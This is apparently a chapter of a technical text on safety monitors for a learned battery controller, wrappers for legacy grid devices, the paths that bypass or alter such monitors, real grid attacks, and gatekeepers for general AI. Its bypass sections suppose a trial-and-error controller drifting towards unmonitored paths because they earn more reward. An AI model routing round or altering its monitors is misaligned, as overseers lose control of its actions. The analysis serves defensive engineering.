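Γ is the probability that the true state falls outside the monitor's range at any time during the run. Each εₜ is the probability that, at step t, the monitor certifies a command that is not safe throughout the range, and η is the probability that the design-time analysis of the system and its fallback fails. The battery's designers might show that Γ is 0.001 and η is 0.0005 for a day's operation. If the monitor uses fixed algebra to turn the range into a power limit, every εₜ is zero and the total is 0.0015. If it instead used a randomised test with an error probability of one in a million each minute, the total would almost double, to 0.0029. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the state.

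The monitor's estimate of the system's state is easy to get wrong. Suppose the state consists of 13 quantities, and the monitor has a range for each that contains the true value 95 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, all 13 ranges are right together only 51 per cent of the time. The ranges must also hold whatever the controller does. If engineers calibrate them on recordings made under one controller, a new controller may take the system to states where the ranges fail, and the engineers would have to redo the safety argument. Ranges based on firm physical limits on the noise avoid this problem.

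The monitor must also limit how it uses information from the controller. It can safely use the controller's suggestions to narrow a certified set of commands, because every command that remains is still certified. But if it skipped the check whenever the controller reported high confidence, a controller that always reported high confidence could issue any command unchecked.

### What no monitor can do

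Sometimes the range of plausible states is so wide that it leaves no useful command. Wan and colleagues prove that a cleverer rule for admitting commands can't overcome this. Take two possible states of the system and a command that is safe in the first but not in the second. For any monitor,

ᾱ + β + δ ≥ 1.

Here ᾱ is the limit on the probability that, in the second state, the monitor certifies a set containing an unsafe command. β is the highest acceptable probability that, in the first state, the monitor leaves out the safe command. δ is the *total variation distance* between the information the monitor receives in the two states, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event the monitor could observe. It is 0 if the information is statistically identical and 1 if the monitor can always tell the states apart.

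In the second state, the monitor admits the command with probability at most ᾱ. Its information differs by at most δ between the two states, so it admits the command in the first state with probability at most ᾱ + δ. To be useful, it must admit the command in the first state with probability at least 1 − β, so 1 − β ≤ ᾱ + δ.

For the battery, let the two states be 100 °C, where five minutes at full power is safe, and 112 °C, where it is not. If the only thermometer is stuck, δ is 0, and a monitor that wrongly allows full power at most 1 per cent of the time must refuse it at least 99 per cent of the time when it would be safe. If the thermometer works but has random errors with a standard deviation of 6 °C, one reading gives a δ of about 0.68. With the same 1 per cent limit, the monitor must then refuse safe full power at least 31 per cent of the time. The best possible test on one reading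 refuses it more often than this minimum, 63 per cent of the time. If the monitor can average four independent readings, the best test refuses safe full power about 5 per cent of the time.

More readings help against random noise, but not when δ stays at 0. An attacker who can create Al-Eryani's matching histories keeps δ at 0, and any monitor must then either be unreliable or often refuse safe commands.

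A gap in what the sensors measure can have a similar effect without an attacker. *Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026), a companion to the paper by Wan and colleagues, separates the part of a safety condition that the measurements carry information about from the part they don't. If the measurements miss any part of the condition, no number of them can certify the command for every state that fits them, even if they distinguish some safe states from some unsafe ones almost perfectly. Suppose the battery's limit applied to the hottest point in the transformer's windings, which is hotter than the surrounding oil by an unknown amount. A thermometer in the oil could distinguish a cool transformer from a hot one, but it could never show that the windings were safe unless that temperature difference had a known upper limit.

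Wan and colleagues describe three ways to keep the system safe without resolving the ambiguity. The monitor can admit only commands that are safe in both states, switch to the fallback if there are none, or rely on an analysis done in advance that rules out the dangerous state. For example, if the battery has been idle for an hour in air at 30 °C, a transformer that started within its limit cannot be above 60 °C, whatever the thermometer reads. The monitor can rely on this only if it can confirm that the battery was idle. Its own record of commands is not enough, because it would not show if the vendor's engineer had been running the battery over the remote connection.

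## Wrapping old devices on the power grid

A monitor on the battery's set-point line can block a dangerous command, but it cannot identify the sender. Much of the equipment on a power grid can check neither who sent a command nor whether it is dangerous. If the battery's inverter dated from the 1990s, it would probably carry out any correctly formatted command, whether it came from the controller or a stranger's laptop. Operators are slow to replace such *legacy devices* and often add wrappers instead. Most of these wrappers check who sent a command rather than what it would do.

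### Why old devices stay, and why they obey

Tsang and Smith (2008), in *YASIR*, expected many grid control devices to serve for 20 to 50 years. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Protecting Intelligent Distributed Power Grids against Cyber Attacks*, a study for the US Department of Energy, gave 20 to 30 years or longer. Owners spread the purchase price over that time, so replacing a working device early is expensive, and it also means an outage. In regulated industries, a modified device may have to be recertified. Even a software update can invalidate a safety certificate, according to Tampere University's security course text *Cross-Cutting Protection*. Major manufacturers issued patches for Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in a widely used encryption library, but most of the embedded computers that control physical processes never received them.

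Many old devices communicate through Modbus or DNP3, two protocols for *SCADA* systems, in which a master station collects measurements from remote devices and sends them commands. The links often carried only 9,600 bits a second, so messages had to be short. The engineers who built these systems cared most about uptime and staff safety, and relied on isolation and obscurity to keep attackers out.

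Suppose the battery's inverter receives its power setting P through serial Modbus. The command takes eight bytes: one for the inverter's address, one for the type of operation, two for the setting to change, two for the new value and two for a checksum. Nothing in it identifies the sender. The checksum lets the inverter discard messages garbled by noise, but anyone can calculate the right checksum for a false command. Secure versions of both protocols exist, but many old devices lack the memory or processing power to run them.

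### A bump in the wire

A *bump in the wire* adds the missing check without changing either device. Engineers cut into the line and insert two modules, one beside each device. The modules share a secret key, and a command then travels in five steps:

1. The master station sends an ordinary message.
2. The module beside it calculates an authentication code from the message, a running count and the secret key, and attaches the code.
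3. The message and its code cross the outside line.
4. The far module repeats the calculation. If the codes match, it removes the code and passes on the original message.
5. The old device receives the bytes it would have received without the modules.

Someone who taps the outside line can't produce a valid code for a false command without the key. Replaying a recorded command also fails, because the count has changed since it was recorded. When the old device replies, the modules swap roles.

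The modules protect only the line between them. Tampere University points out that this does not help if an attacker has taken over a device at one end. A module beside a compromised master station would attach valid codes to the attacker's commands.

### YASIR and the cost of waiting

The receiving module can't check a message until it has the whole message and its code. If it forwards nothing until then, it delays every command. At 9,600 baud, a byte takes about 1 ms to send, so two modules that each store a message before forwarding it add about 40 ms for a 20-byte message and half a second for a 250-byte one.

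Tsang and Smith, at Dartmouth College, designed YASIR ("Yet Another SecurIty Retrofit") to avoid this wait. The sending module encrypts and forwards each byte as it arrives, then adds a 12-byte authentication code and a 4-byte sequence number at the end of the message. The receiving module decrypts the bytes and relays them to the old device, but stays 14 byte times behind. When only the last byte remains, the module has received the whole code. It sends that byte if the code is correct. Otherwise, it sends a different byte that makes the checksum fail, and the old device discards the message as if noise had garbled it.

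Of those 14 byte times, 12 are for the code and 2 for recognising where the message ends. The sending module needs up to 4 more to detect the message's boundaries, so the total is at most 18, however long the message is. The sequence number adds no delay, because the receiving module keeps its own count and uses the number only to resynchronise after losing a message.

| Added delay | 20-byte message | 250-byte message |
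|---|---|---|
| Both modules hold the message back, 9,600 baud | 40 ms | 500 ms |
| YASIR, 9,600 baud | 18 ms | 18 ms |
| Both modules hold the message back, 115,200 baud | 3 ms | 42 ms |
| YASIR, 115,200 baud | 1.5 ms | 1.5 ms |

Tsang and Smith cite an industry standard that allows 10 ms for some protection messages within a substation and up to 200 ms for replies to the master station's polls. At 9,600 baud, a 20-byte message takes 20 ms to send, so no security design could meet the 10 ms limit on such a line. A 100-byte reply takes 100 ms to send at that speed. With YASIR the total is 118 ms, which is within the 200 ms limit, while modules that held the reply back would raise it to 300 ms. Wei and colleagues give a limit of 1 ms for relays that coordinate their protection, which YASIR would exceed at either speed.

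The design uses the old device's checksum, meant to catch noise, to reject forged commands. Most of a forged command still reaches the device, so the design relies on the device to read the whole message and reject a bad checksum before acting. For protocols that state each message's length at the start, Tsang and Smith offer a variant that relies on the device's length check.

An earlier design from the American Gas Association used the same technique with a delay of 32 byte times, but a forged message had at least one chance in 65,536 of getting through. At one attempt a second, an attacker could expect to succeed within about 18 hours. An attacker would have to search about 2⁸⁰ possibilities to defeat YASIR's code. Tsang and Smith built a prototype on a microcontroller, but the limit of 18 byte times comes from counting the bytes each module has to wait for, not from measurements.

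### Gateways, tunnels and secure protocols

On newer networks, the bump in the wire is usually a *security gateway*, which may also filter traffic and keep logs. Two gateways can set up an encrypted tunnel, typically using the IPsec standard. The tunnel carries almost any protocol, so the devices behind the gateways don't need to be changed.

Owners who can upgrade a device can instead end the tunnel inside it or use a protocol that does the authentication. In DNP3 Secure Authentication, the device answers a critical command with a challenge and carries out the command only after the master station returns a valid code. A quicker mode attaches the code to the command and skips the challenge.

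| Arrangement | Device | Cable beside the device | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel between gateways | Unchanged | Unprotected | Extra hardware that needs frequent patches |
| Tunnel that ends inside the device | Upgraded or replaced | Protected | The device itself needs more patches |
| Authentication in the protocol | Upgraded or replaced | Protected from forgery, but readable | Extra traffic and incompatible versions |

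*All About Eve* (Rosborough, Gordon and Waldron, 2019) describes how these arrangements worked at Exelon, a US utility company. Its subsidiary Pepco put DNP3 Secure Authentication on about 100 remote devices. Versions of the protocol were incompatible, and engineers had to work directly with manufacturers to get devices communicating. On one network of 20 to 40 devices, authenticating every command took several extra packets. When communication became erratic, the master stations kept retrying, and the added traffic made more devices fail. IPsec was reliable on thousands of Exelon's devices, although a single device with a round trip of more than 3 seconds could cause a denial of service. Where the tunnel ended in a separate gateway, Exelon needed extra alarms and physical controls to protect the cabinet.

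Two of the three authors worked for Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories, which sells grid security equipment, including a serial encryption device that Tsang and Smith had reviewed. Exelon also used the two protocols on different networks and at different scales, so its experience is weak evidence that IPsec is better in general. The finding about the cabinet is firmer because a gateway cannot protect a cable on its unprotected side.

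Rosborough and colleagues also report an argument for wrapping devices that already have a secure protocol. DNP3 is a large protocol, and its implementations contain many flaws that an attacker can exploit with malformed messages if the protocol is exposed directly to an untrusted network. Putting a simpler, well-tested security layer in front of it leaves less code exposed. Saltzer and Schroeder's case for small checking mechanisms applies here too, but a gateway is rarely as small or as fixed as a monitor that enforces P ≤ 0.81. The gateway runs general network software, and its owners have to keep updating it.

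Keys also need to be changed. Tsang and Smith suggested changing them about once a day but left the method to other systems. Rosborough and colleagues report an industry rule of thumb that, without an automated system, nobody changes a device's keys after installation.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in guidance that MeriTalk reported in February 2026 that secure industrial protocols have been available for more than twenty years but are not widely used. CISA interviewed operators in energy, water, transport, chemicals and food, and Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises their reasons. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the original component, sometimes plus licence fees. Most of the operators found it hard to manage the certificates that prove each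 device's identity, and some feared that an expired certificate would make a device drop a critical safety message. They also worried about delay, since one standard allows certain protection messages only 3 ms from end to end.

A sender can secure a message by *signing* it, which adds a code that proves its origin and leaves the contents readable. Many operators resisted securing messages partly because they assumed it required encryption, which would hide the contents from the tools they use to find faults and intrusions. CISA recommended signing messages widely and encrypting only sensitive data such as passwords.

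The interviews explain why operators hesitate but do not measure how many devices still accept unsigned commands. If upgrades remain this expensive, many owners will probably keep choosing gateways. Help Net Security notes that a gateway protects only what it covers.

### Checking what a command would do

A command with a valid code comes from the right sender but can still be dangerous. If the learned controller commands full power when the transformer is at 107 °C, a bump in the wire would authenticate and deliver the command, and the transformer would pass its limit in less than five minutes. A monitor that enforces P ≤ 0.81 would block that command, but it would pass a forged command to run at 0.5 when the owner wanted the battery idle. The battery needs both checks, and the monitor belongs between the receiving module and the inverter, where it can check each command just before the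 inverter receives it.

*Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2021) combines the two checks in a device called a *protection agent*. Many old devices share a cable that carries every message to all of them, so a single agent can monitor the commands for a whole group. Whenever the master station sends a command, it also sends the agent an authenticated copy over a separate, secure channel.

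The agent first tests each command on the shared cable against local rules. A rule might ban remote software updates or limit a setting to a range. The agent then looks for a matching authenticated copy of the command. If the command breaks a rule or the master station does not confirm that it sent the command, the agent sends a new command to reverse it. For the most urgent types of command, the agent reverses the command immediately and checks with the master station afterwards.

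Chan and Zhou estimate that one agent can replace at least 30 bump-in-the-wire devices. However, the agent cannot block a false command, because commands do not pass through it. By the time it responds, the old device has already received the command. In a test with ordinary computers standing in for grid equipment, the agent issued a reversing command after 45.5 ms on average. When it wrongly reversed a genuine command, it took 175 ms to correct the mistake. Chan and Zhou judge both times acceptable against a limit of 540 ms for SCADA transactions.

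That comparison matters less than how much damage the equipment can suffer before the agent reverses the command. The battery's transformer warms by at most 2 °C a minute, so 45 ms at full power would do it no harm. Wei and colleagues mention a much more dangerous case, in which a false command energises a line while people are working on it. Reversing that command 45 ms later could be too late. The test measured only speed, not how often the agent would miss a harmful command or reverse a safe one.

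Fixed limits on individual settings work poorly for switching commands, because whether a command is safe depends on the rest of the network. Suppose three identical lines bring 150 megawatts to a town, 50 on each, and each line can safely carry 80. If an operator opens one line, the other two carry 75 each, which is safe. If the operator then opens a second line with the same kind of command, the last line has to carry all 150 and overloads.

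A *power-flow model* can distinguish them by calculating how power would divide among the remaining lines. Chan and Zhou's agent uses fixed rules instead, although their design allows other ways of detecting false commands. A monitor that held each command until the calculation finished would have to be fast, because Wei and colleagues give a limit of 100 ms for critical commands from a control centre to a substation. If it let the command through and reversed it later, it would have the same weakness as the protection agent.

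The calculation also requires data on which lines are in service. If a false reading shows the first line as closed when it is open, the model will approve the command that overloads the last one.

### The legacy link

A gateway and a monitor can both work correctly while an attacker controls the old device from a metre away. The device still accepts unauthenticated commands, and a cable still connects it to the gateway. Kaniewski, Lohmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Securing The Forgotten Link*, call this connection the *legacy link*. (The paper's header dates the conference where it was to appear to August 2025, but Linköping University (2026), the host, gives August 2026.)

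Wei and colleagues described a similar gap in substations in 2010. Gateways were meant to stop attackers on the outside network, but an engineer who plugged a laptop into the substation's own network bypassed the gateway and could change the settings of protective relays.

Kaniewski and colleagues consider four attacks on the legacy link. An attacker can damage or unplug the cable, connect an unauthorised device, replace the old device with an impostor, or insert hardware that reads and alters the messages passing through. (Security engineers call the last a *man-in-the-middle* attack.) The old device cannot prove its identity cryptographically, so the defences have to rely on its surroundings and its habits. The paper assesses eleven measures, four physical, six technical and one operational:

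| Measure | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cable lock | Holds the plug in its socket | An attacker can cut the cable |
| Enclosure | Shuts the device, cable and gateway in a cabinet | Makes maintenance harder |
| Security seal | Breaks when someone opens the cabinet or removes the plug | Staff notice only at their next visit |
| Sensor | Raises an alarm when a door opens or a plug comes out | An attacker who knows where it is may trick it |
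| Access control list | Makes the gateway accept only the old device's network address | An attacker can copy the address |
| Link-down detection | Reports any break in the connection | A restart also triggers it |
| Packet-number monitoring | Checks that packets follow the device's usual numbering | A restart can cause false alarms |
| Reachability test | Times the device's replies to a test message | Normal delays vary too much |
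| Connectivity test | Checks that the expected network services respond | An attacker can imitate them after studying the device |
| Identification request | Asks for details such as a serial number | The real device still answers during a man-in-the-middle attack |
| Visual check | Sends staff to look for tampering | Costly, and slow if visits are rare |

They compare the measures by five criteria:

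- how a measure detects an attack, how soon and how reliably;
- whether it suits the site, which includes whether it adds traffic, needs power and keeps working after the device restarts;
- what it costs to install, maintain and restore after an incident;
- which of the four attacks it prevents or detects;
- which requirements it meets from two international security standards, ISO/IEC 27002 and IEC 62443.

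One of Kaniewski and colleagues' two use cases is an electricity distribution site in an unsupervised outdoor area, where a DNP3 controller and its gateway sit in a locked cabinet that staff seldom visit. The researchers first rule out seals and visual checks, which depend on people, and the reachability test, which is unreliable. They also reject a cable lock because the cabinet makes it redundant, packet-number monitoring because it would need attention after every restart, and the connectivity test because it would burden the controller more than an identification request. This leaves the cabinet, a sensor on its door, an access control list and the identification request. Together these deal with three of the attacks directly, but with a man-in-the-middle attack only indirectly, by detecting that someone has opened the cabinet.

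That makes the door sensor more important than the selection suggests. Kaniewski and colleagues rate sensors as detecting tampering "often" and link-down detection as detecting it "always". They treat link-down detection as an optional backup because it reacts only after someone has disconnected the cable. At a site that staff rarely visit, the backup seems worth its low running cost. Without it, an attacker who defeats one sensor can splice in a device and alter messages while the controller keeps answering identification requests correctly. The researchers based all these ratings on their own judgement and best practice. They did not attack a real installation, and they excluded attacks on the gateway itself.

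Several of the measures also protect the network better than they protect the device. An access control list filters what enters the gateway from the legacy link, but not what an intruder sends to the device. Suppose someone opens the battery's cabinet, unplugs the inverter from the gateway and plugs in a laptop. The laptop can set P to 1, and neither the gateway nor a monitor on the gateway's side of the cable will receive that command. The door sensor and link-down detection would raise an alarm, and the inverter would stop answering identification requests. If the transformer was at 100 °C, the operators would then have about 13 minutes before it reached its limit. With the inverter unplugged from the gateway, they could not use the gateway to lower the power and would need another way to disconnect the battery, such as a separate circuit breaker.

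## Paths that go round the wrapper

An intruder who plugs a laptop into the battery's inverter bypasses the monitor, which is on a different cable. Proofs about monitors exclude such cases through the no-bypass assumption, that the controller can reach the equipment only through the monitor. Wan and colleagues' theorem depends on this assumption but doesn't help establish it, so engineers have to examine the installation itself to check that it holds.

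### What a bypass adds to the risk

In the earlier example, the battery's designers limited the risk of breaking the safety requirement to 0.0015 a day. Suppose that on one day in 100 a technician leaves a service cable connected between the controller's computer and the inverter, so that the controller can set the power directly. In the worst case, the controller causes a violation on every such day. The limit on the daily risk becomes

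0.0015 + 0.01 = 0.0115,

and the cable accounts for 87 per cent of it. Making every other term ten times smaller would lower the total only to 0.01015. Leaving the cable connected half as often would lower it to 0.0065. Even one day a year would add 0.0027 to the average daily risk, more than all the other terms together.

Wan and colleagues also give a lower limit on the probability of a violation. If the controller can reach the equipment directly with probability p, the limit is p times the rate at which the controller chooses unsafe commands. Strictly, this is the probability that an unsafe command reaches the equipment, and some of these commands do no harm, because the paper's definition of "unsafe" includes any command that merely lacks a proof of safety.

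The product can be small. If the battery's controller chooses an unsafe command on one day in 1,000, the cable adds a risk of about one in 100,000 a day. But the controller's next retraining may change that risk, so with the cable in place the engineers again need a safety argument about the controller.

### The weakest path

Most installations have several paths to the equipment, and some have better monitors than others. Let w be the share of unsafe commands that takes a given path, and m the fraction of them that the monitor there misses. On an unwrapped path, m is 1. If the unsafe commands come from random faults, the fraction that gets through is the sum over all paths:

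w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Suppose 99 per cent of unsafe commands arrive on the battery's set-point line, where the monitor misses one in a million, and 1 per cent arrive over the vendor's remote connection, where there is no monitor. Then

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01.

About 1 per cent of unsafe commands get through, some 10,000 times the monitor's miss rate. A monitor that missed only one in a billion would reduce the number getting through by about 0.01 per cent, whereas halving the traffic on the remote connection, which bypasses the monitor, would halve it.

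Operators may know how much of their traffic takes each path, but w is a share of the *unsafe* commands, which is harder to measure. Engineers tend to use a remote connection when something has already gone wrong, so it might carry 1 per cent of all commands but 20 per cent of the unsafe ones, which would then get through.

The sum does not apply to an adversary, who can send every command down the path with the largest m. For the battery, that path is the remote connection, and an attacker who can reach it gets every command through. Cutting the connection's share of normal traffic from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent would make random faults 100 times less likely to get through, but would not hinder the attacker. A controller that learns by trial and error can come to resemble an adversary without any intent, because training will shift more commands onto an unwrapped path if commands there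 earn more reward.

"Weakest link" is therefore the right model when any one of several paths is enough to reach the equipment. It is the wrong model for layers in series, where a command has to get through all of them. If a login check on the remote connection stops 99 per cent of intruders, and a monitor behind it misses one unsafe command in 1,000, an intruder's command gets through with probability

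0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001.

Even the weaker layer helps here, but multiplying the probabilities assumes that the layers fail independently. If the stolen password also lets an intruder switch off the monitor, the second factor becomes 1 and the probability rises to 0.01. Engineers assessing a real installation have to multiply the probabilities along each path, then add the results or take the highest.

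### Kinds of unwrapped path

The paths that go round a monitor, or change it, fall into seven groups. Some belong to more than one group, such as an update that the vendor sends over its remote connection.

| Kind of path | How it could defeat the battery's monitor |
|---|---|
| Lower-level interface | A program on the inverter's processor changes the switching pulses directly, so no value of P crosses the set-point line |
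| Undocumented function | A factory test mode makes the inverter ignore the set-point line and follow a stored power profile |
| Maintenance access | The vendor's engineer sets P to 1 over the remote connection |
| Physical link | A technician sets the power at the local panel, or an intruder plugs into the inverter |
| Configuration and updates | An update raises the monitor's limit from 0.81 to 1 |
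| People acting on outputs | The controller's display recommends more power, and a technician turns it up at the panel |
| Sequence of permitted actions | The controller swings P between 0 and 0.81 every few seconds, which disturbs the grid although each command is within the limit |

Meeson and colleagues found the first two kinds of path in ordinary software in 1997. The legacy link between an old device and its gateway is a physical link. Configuration paths, unlike most of the others, lead to the monitor. After the update in the table, the monitor still checks every command on the set-point line, but it approves full power.

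Human operators are a path around the wrapper that is easy to leave off a diagram because no cable represents them. In Control Global's *Control system cyber incidents* (2025), Joe Weiss, a control engineer and consultant, describes a metals refinery where the operators' displays showed normal performance while measurements taken directly from the signal wires revealed failed sensors, wrongly set valves and pumps running badly. An operator who trusts such a display may give a harmful command with full authority. Weiss also reports that US grid security rules exclude process sensors, although the body that writes the rules has said a sensor would count if false data from it influenced a dispatcher's decision within 15 minutes. He argues in the article for changing the rules, and he thinks even the 15-minute test is too loose because control systems act in less than a second.

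A monitor that checks one command at a time is poorly suited to catching harm caused by a sequence of commands. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory demonstrated an example called Aurora. If a circuit breaker disconnects a generator and reconnects it when it is out of step with the grid, the grid pulls the generator back into step with enough force to damage it. Opening and closing the breaker are both routine commands, and the damage comes from their timing.

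No attacker is necessary. Weiss describes a power plant in Florida where one faulty sensor made a turbine's output swing by 200 megawatts. The swings spread through the eastern US grid and were still 50 megawatts in New England. Each movement of the turbine's valves was presumably within its normal range.

Adding a second monitor to an unwrapped path can create a new problem of this kind. Suppose the set-point line and the remote connection each have a monitor that allows an hour at full power from a cold start, but tracks only the commands on its own path. The controller runs the transformer at full power for an hour, which brings it to 106 °C. The vendor's engineer then starts another hour through the remote connection, and the transformer passes its 110 °C limit about six minutes later, even though both monitors have followed their rules. Wan and colleagues limit their theorem to a single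 monitor for a related reason. With several monitors on separate channels, the information available to each one depends on what the others have done, and the risk calculation would have to be redone.

New equipment adds its own paths round the wrapper. In *Organising AI for safety*, Gazos, Kahn and colleagues (2025) reviewed published designs for learned controllers in microgrids, which are local networks that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone. Most such controllers were still at the research stage. They argue that combining a learned controller with familiar equipment adds interactions that create unexpected vulnerabilities, especially where one component serves several functions. The battery could become vulnerable in this way because a learned controller may need a connection for weather forecasts, electricity prices and retrained versions of itself, none of which a simple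 timer would need.

### Ukraine, December 2015

On 23 December 2015 attackers broke into three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and opened circuit breakers at more than 50 substations, according to the *Precursor Analysis Report* (2025) from CyOTE, a US programme on industrial control system security. About 225,000 customers lost power.

Dark Reading's *Lessons From The Ukraine Electric Grid Hack* reports that the attackers used stolen login details to operate the control systems remotely. Their commands to open breakers were ordinary ones, sent through accounts authorised to give them. A bump-in-the-wire device between the control centre and a substation would probably have authenticated and delivered those commands.

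The security training organisation SANS concluded that the attackers had also prevented dispatchers from seeing the true state of the network and had tried to delay the recovery by wiping servers. They corrupted the firmware of converters that connect serial equipment in the substations to the network. Those converters sit in front of the equipment, as a gateway sits in front of an old device, so damaging them cuts off the operators' own route to it.

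The case is unusually well documented, although much of the public analysis draws on the same few accounts. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* is based on interviews with staff at the companies. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, compiled information that was already public. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state actors.

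### Triton, 2017

The Triton attack targeted a safety monitor. Many industrial plants have a *safety instrumented system*, a set of controllers separate from the ones that run the process. These safety controllers detect dangerous conditions and bring the process to a safe state or shut it down, much as a Simplex monitor and its fallback do. MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) dates the attack to August 2017, when attackers used malware written for one model of safety controller against a plant in the Middle East.

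According to CISA, the TRITON malware could work only if the attackers had access to the safety network and the physical key switch on the controller was in the "program" position. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* describes how the attackers moved from the office network through the plant's control network to the safety system. Nobody can change the controller's program when the switch is in the "run" position, but the plant had left it in "program" during normal operation.

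The HatMan malware could change what the safety controllers did while they were running. The danger, according to CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), was that a plant could lose its ability to fail safely. SecurityWeek reported at the time that the actual result was a shutdown.

For the weakest-path calculation, altering a monitor is worse than bypassing it. An attacker who finds an unwrapped path gets commands through on that path only, while one who alters the monitor raises m towards 1 on every path it guards, and its displays may still look normal. Losing the safety system does not cause an accident unless the process also becomes dangerous, which is rare in most plants. But the attackers reached the safety system through the control network, so they may have been able to cause both.

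One security company initially suspected Iran, but the US government later attributed the malware to a research institute controlled by the Russian government. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to display an alarm whenever the switch is in the program position, and to remove the key and lock it away.

### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold weather and snowstorms, attackers struck at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two heat and power plants and a manufacturer. CERT Polska, the national computer security incident response team, examined the damaged equipment and published two reports.

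The first, CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, covers the farms. Each farm connects to the grid at a substation that is usually unstaffed, so engineers log in remotely. A single device handled these logins from the internet and also served as the firewall between the substation's internal networks. At every farm, this device required only a password. An intruder with administrator rights on it controlled both the login and the firewall, so the firewall added no protection, even though the two would appear on a diagram as layers in series.

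The attackers reached the controllers behind it that relay commands from the grid company. Many still had their factory passwords. At most of the farms, the attackers used the update path to load corrupted firmware, which left the controllers unable to start. Some controllers could check an update's digital signature, but owners had to switch the check on, and none had. An attacker could also have bypassed the check through a flaw in it, and the manufacturer fixed the flaw only in a later version.

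The grid companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. CERT Polska judged that the attackers had enough access to risk interrupting generation, but that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Utility Dive described the attack as having nearly crippled power in part of the country, which is hard to reconcile with that analysis.

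At the larger heat and power plant, which supplies almost half a million customers, the attackers stole information and passwords over several months, then tried to erase data across the plant's computers. Security software on those computers, a later layer of defence, detected and blocked the attempt after the earlier layers had failed.

The attack on the smaller plant took more than three months to reconstruct. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces it back to one of the wind farms. Polish grid companies require a serial link for their communication with a farm's controller, which leaves an intruder at the farm only a narrow channel into the grid company's network. This farm's mobile router had the required link, but it also had a second port, used for administering the router, that was connected to a network the attackers already controlled.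 The grid company had set no requirements for that port.

The attackers used the router to enter a private mobile network that the grid company ran for its remote equipment. Any device on that network could contact any other, including a controller at a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. The controller's administration page still had the factory password, and the controller was also connected to the plant's own control network.

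The attackers tried and failed to log in to the firewall at the plant's boundary, then failed again three days later. These failures did not stop them because they were already inside the boundary.

After about a week of exploring, the attackers stopped several of the plant's controllers. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. Staff restored the controllers from backups while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

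The attackers needed every one of the route's many steps, so a barrier that held at the farm's login, the router, the mobile network or the plant's controller would have stopped them. The chances of getting past each layer in a series multiply to a small number only if each layer usually stops an intruder, and on this route none did.

The plant's managers first blamed the stoppage on a mistake by a contractor working there that morning. CERT Polska investigated it as an attack because it knew of the other attacks. The attackers had wrecked the controller they entered through, and the staff's repairs erased logs on the controllers the attackers had stopped. Other plants may well have recorded a similar event as a fault, so published cases probably understate how often attackers find such paths. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack through a private mobile network. It surveyed organisations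 that use these networks and found that the same open setting is common in Poland, and it believes the setting is widespread abroad.

In July 2026 the UK and the EU attributed the December attacks to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

### Other incidents in 2025 and 2026

Less skilled attackers also look for open maintenance access. In a joint advisory in December 2025, CISA and other agencies warned that pro-Russian activist groups were exploiting remote-control screens that operators had left reachable from outside. The attacks targeted the water, food and energy sectors, and their effects included some physical damage.

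In July 2026 a small British power generator went offline after an attack that the press linked to Iran. Unnamed sources said the outage lasted four days. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that a minister confirmed a cyber incident had affected a "small-scale energy generator". Nobody has disclosed which path was open, so other operators can't check whether they have the same one.

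Grid companies make no-bypass claims in public. Zoë Yujnovich, chief executive of National Grid, told the Financial Times that the company had ring-fenced its transmission controls from its wider computer network. If a phishing message infected her laptop, she said, "it's not going to find a way into the control system". London Business News' *Could Britain be plunged into darkness?* also quotes her as saying that attackers' capabilities seemed to be advancing faster. Her assurance concerns the path from the office network, but the attackers at the smaller Polish plant came in over a mobile network that another company ran.

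## Gatekeepers for general AI systems and agents

The battery's monitor has to check one number on one line. Some AI researchers want to put a similar check between a general AI system and everything it could affect. Such a system might write software, give medical advice or run a power grid. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has called this kind of check a *gatekeeper*. A gatekeeper lets through only actions that provably meet a formal specification.

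*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general design. It argues against relying on tests because testers miss things. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade. Once engineers had a deeper theory of structures, the rate fell below 0.4 per cent a decade.

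### World model, specification and verifier

The design has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically what each output of the AI would lead to. A *safety specification* defines which outcomes are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, showing that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The battery already has simple versions of all three:

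| Part | For the battery | For a general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| World model | The transformer's temperature formula | How people, companies and machines respond to whatever it writes or does |
| Safety specification | The transformer stays at or below 110 °C | Nobody comes to serious harm |
| Verifier | A few lines of algebra | A program that checks proofs too long for a person to write |

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of their framework by how much safety it would give if it worked. For world models, level 0 means having no model, level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a set of causal models that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics. For verifiers, a standard set of tests is at level 2, and a proof short enough for people to read is at level 10, the highest. Only verifiers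 at levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees, because those below level 8 provide no measure of how much they have left unchecked.

The specification must be something the AI can satisfy completely. "Keep the transformer at or below 110 °C" qualifies, but "keep the transformer as cool as possible" does not, because an AI could always find a reason to do more.

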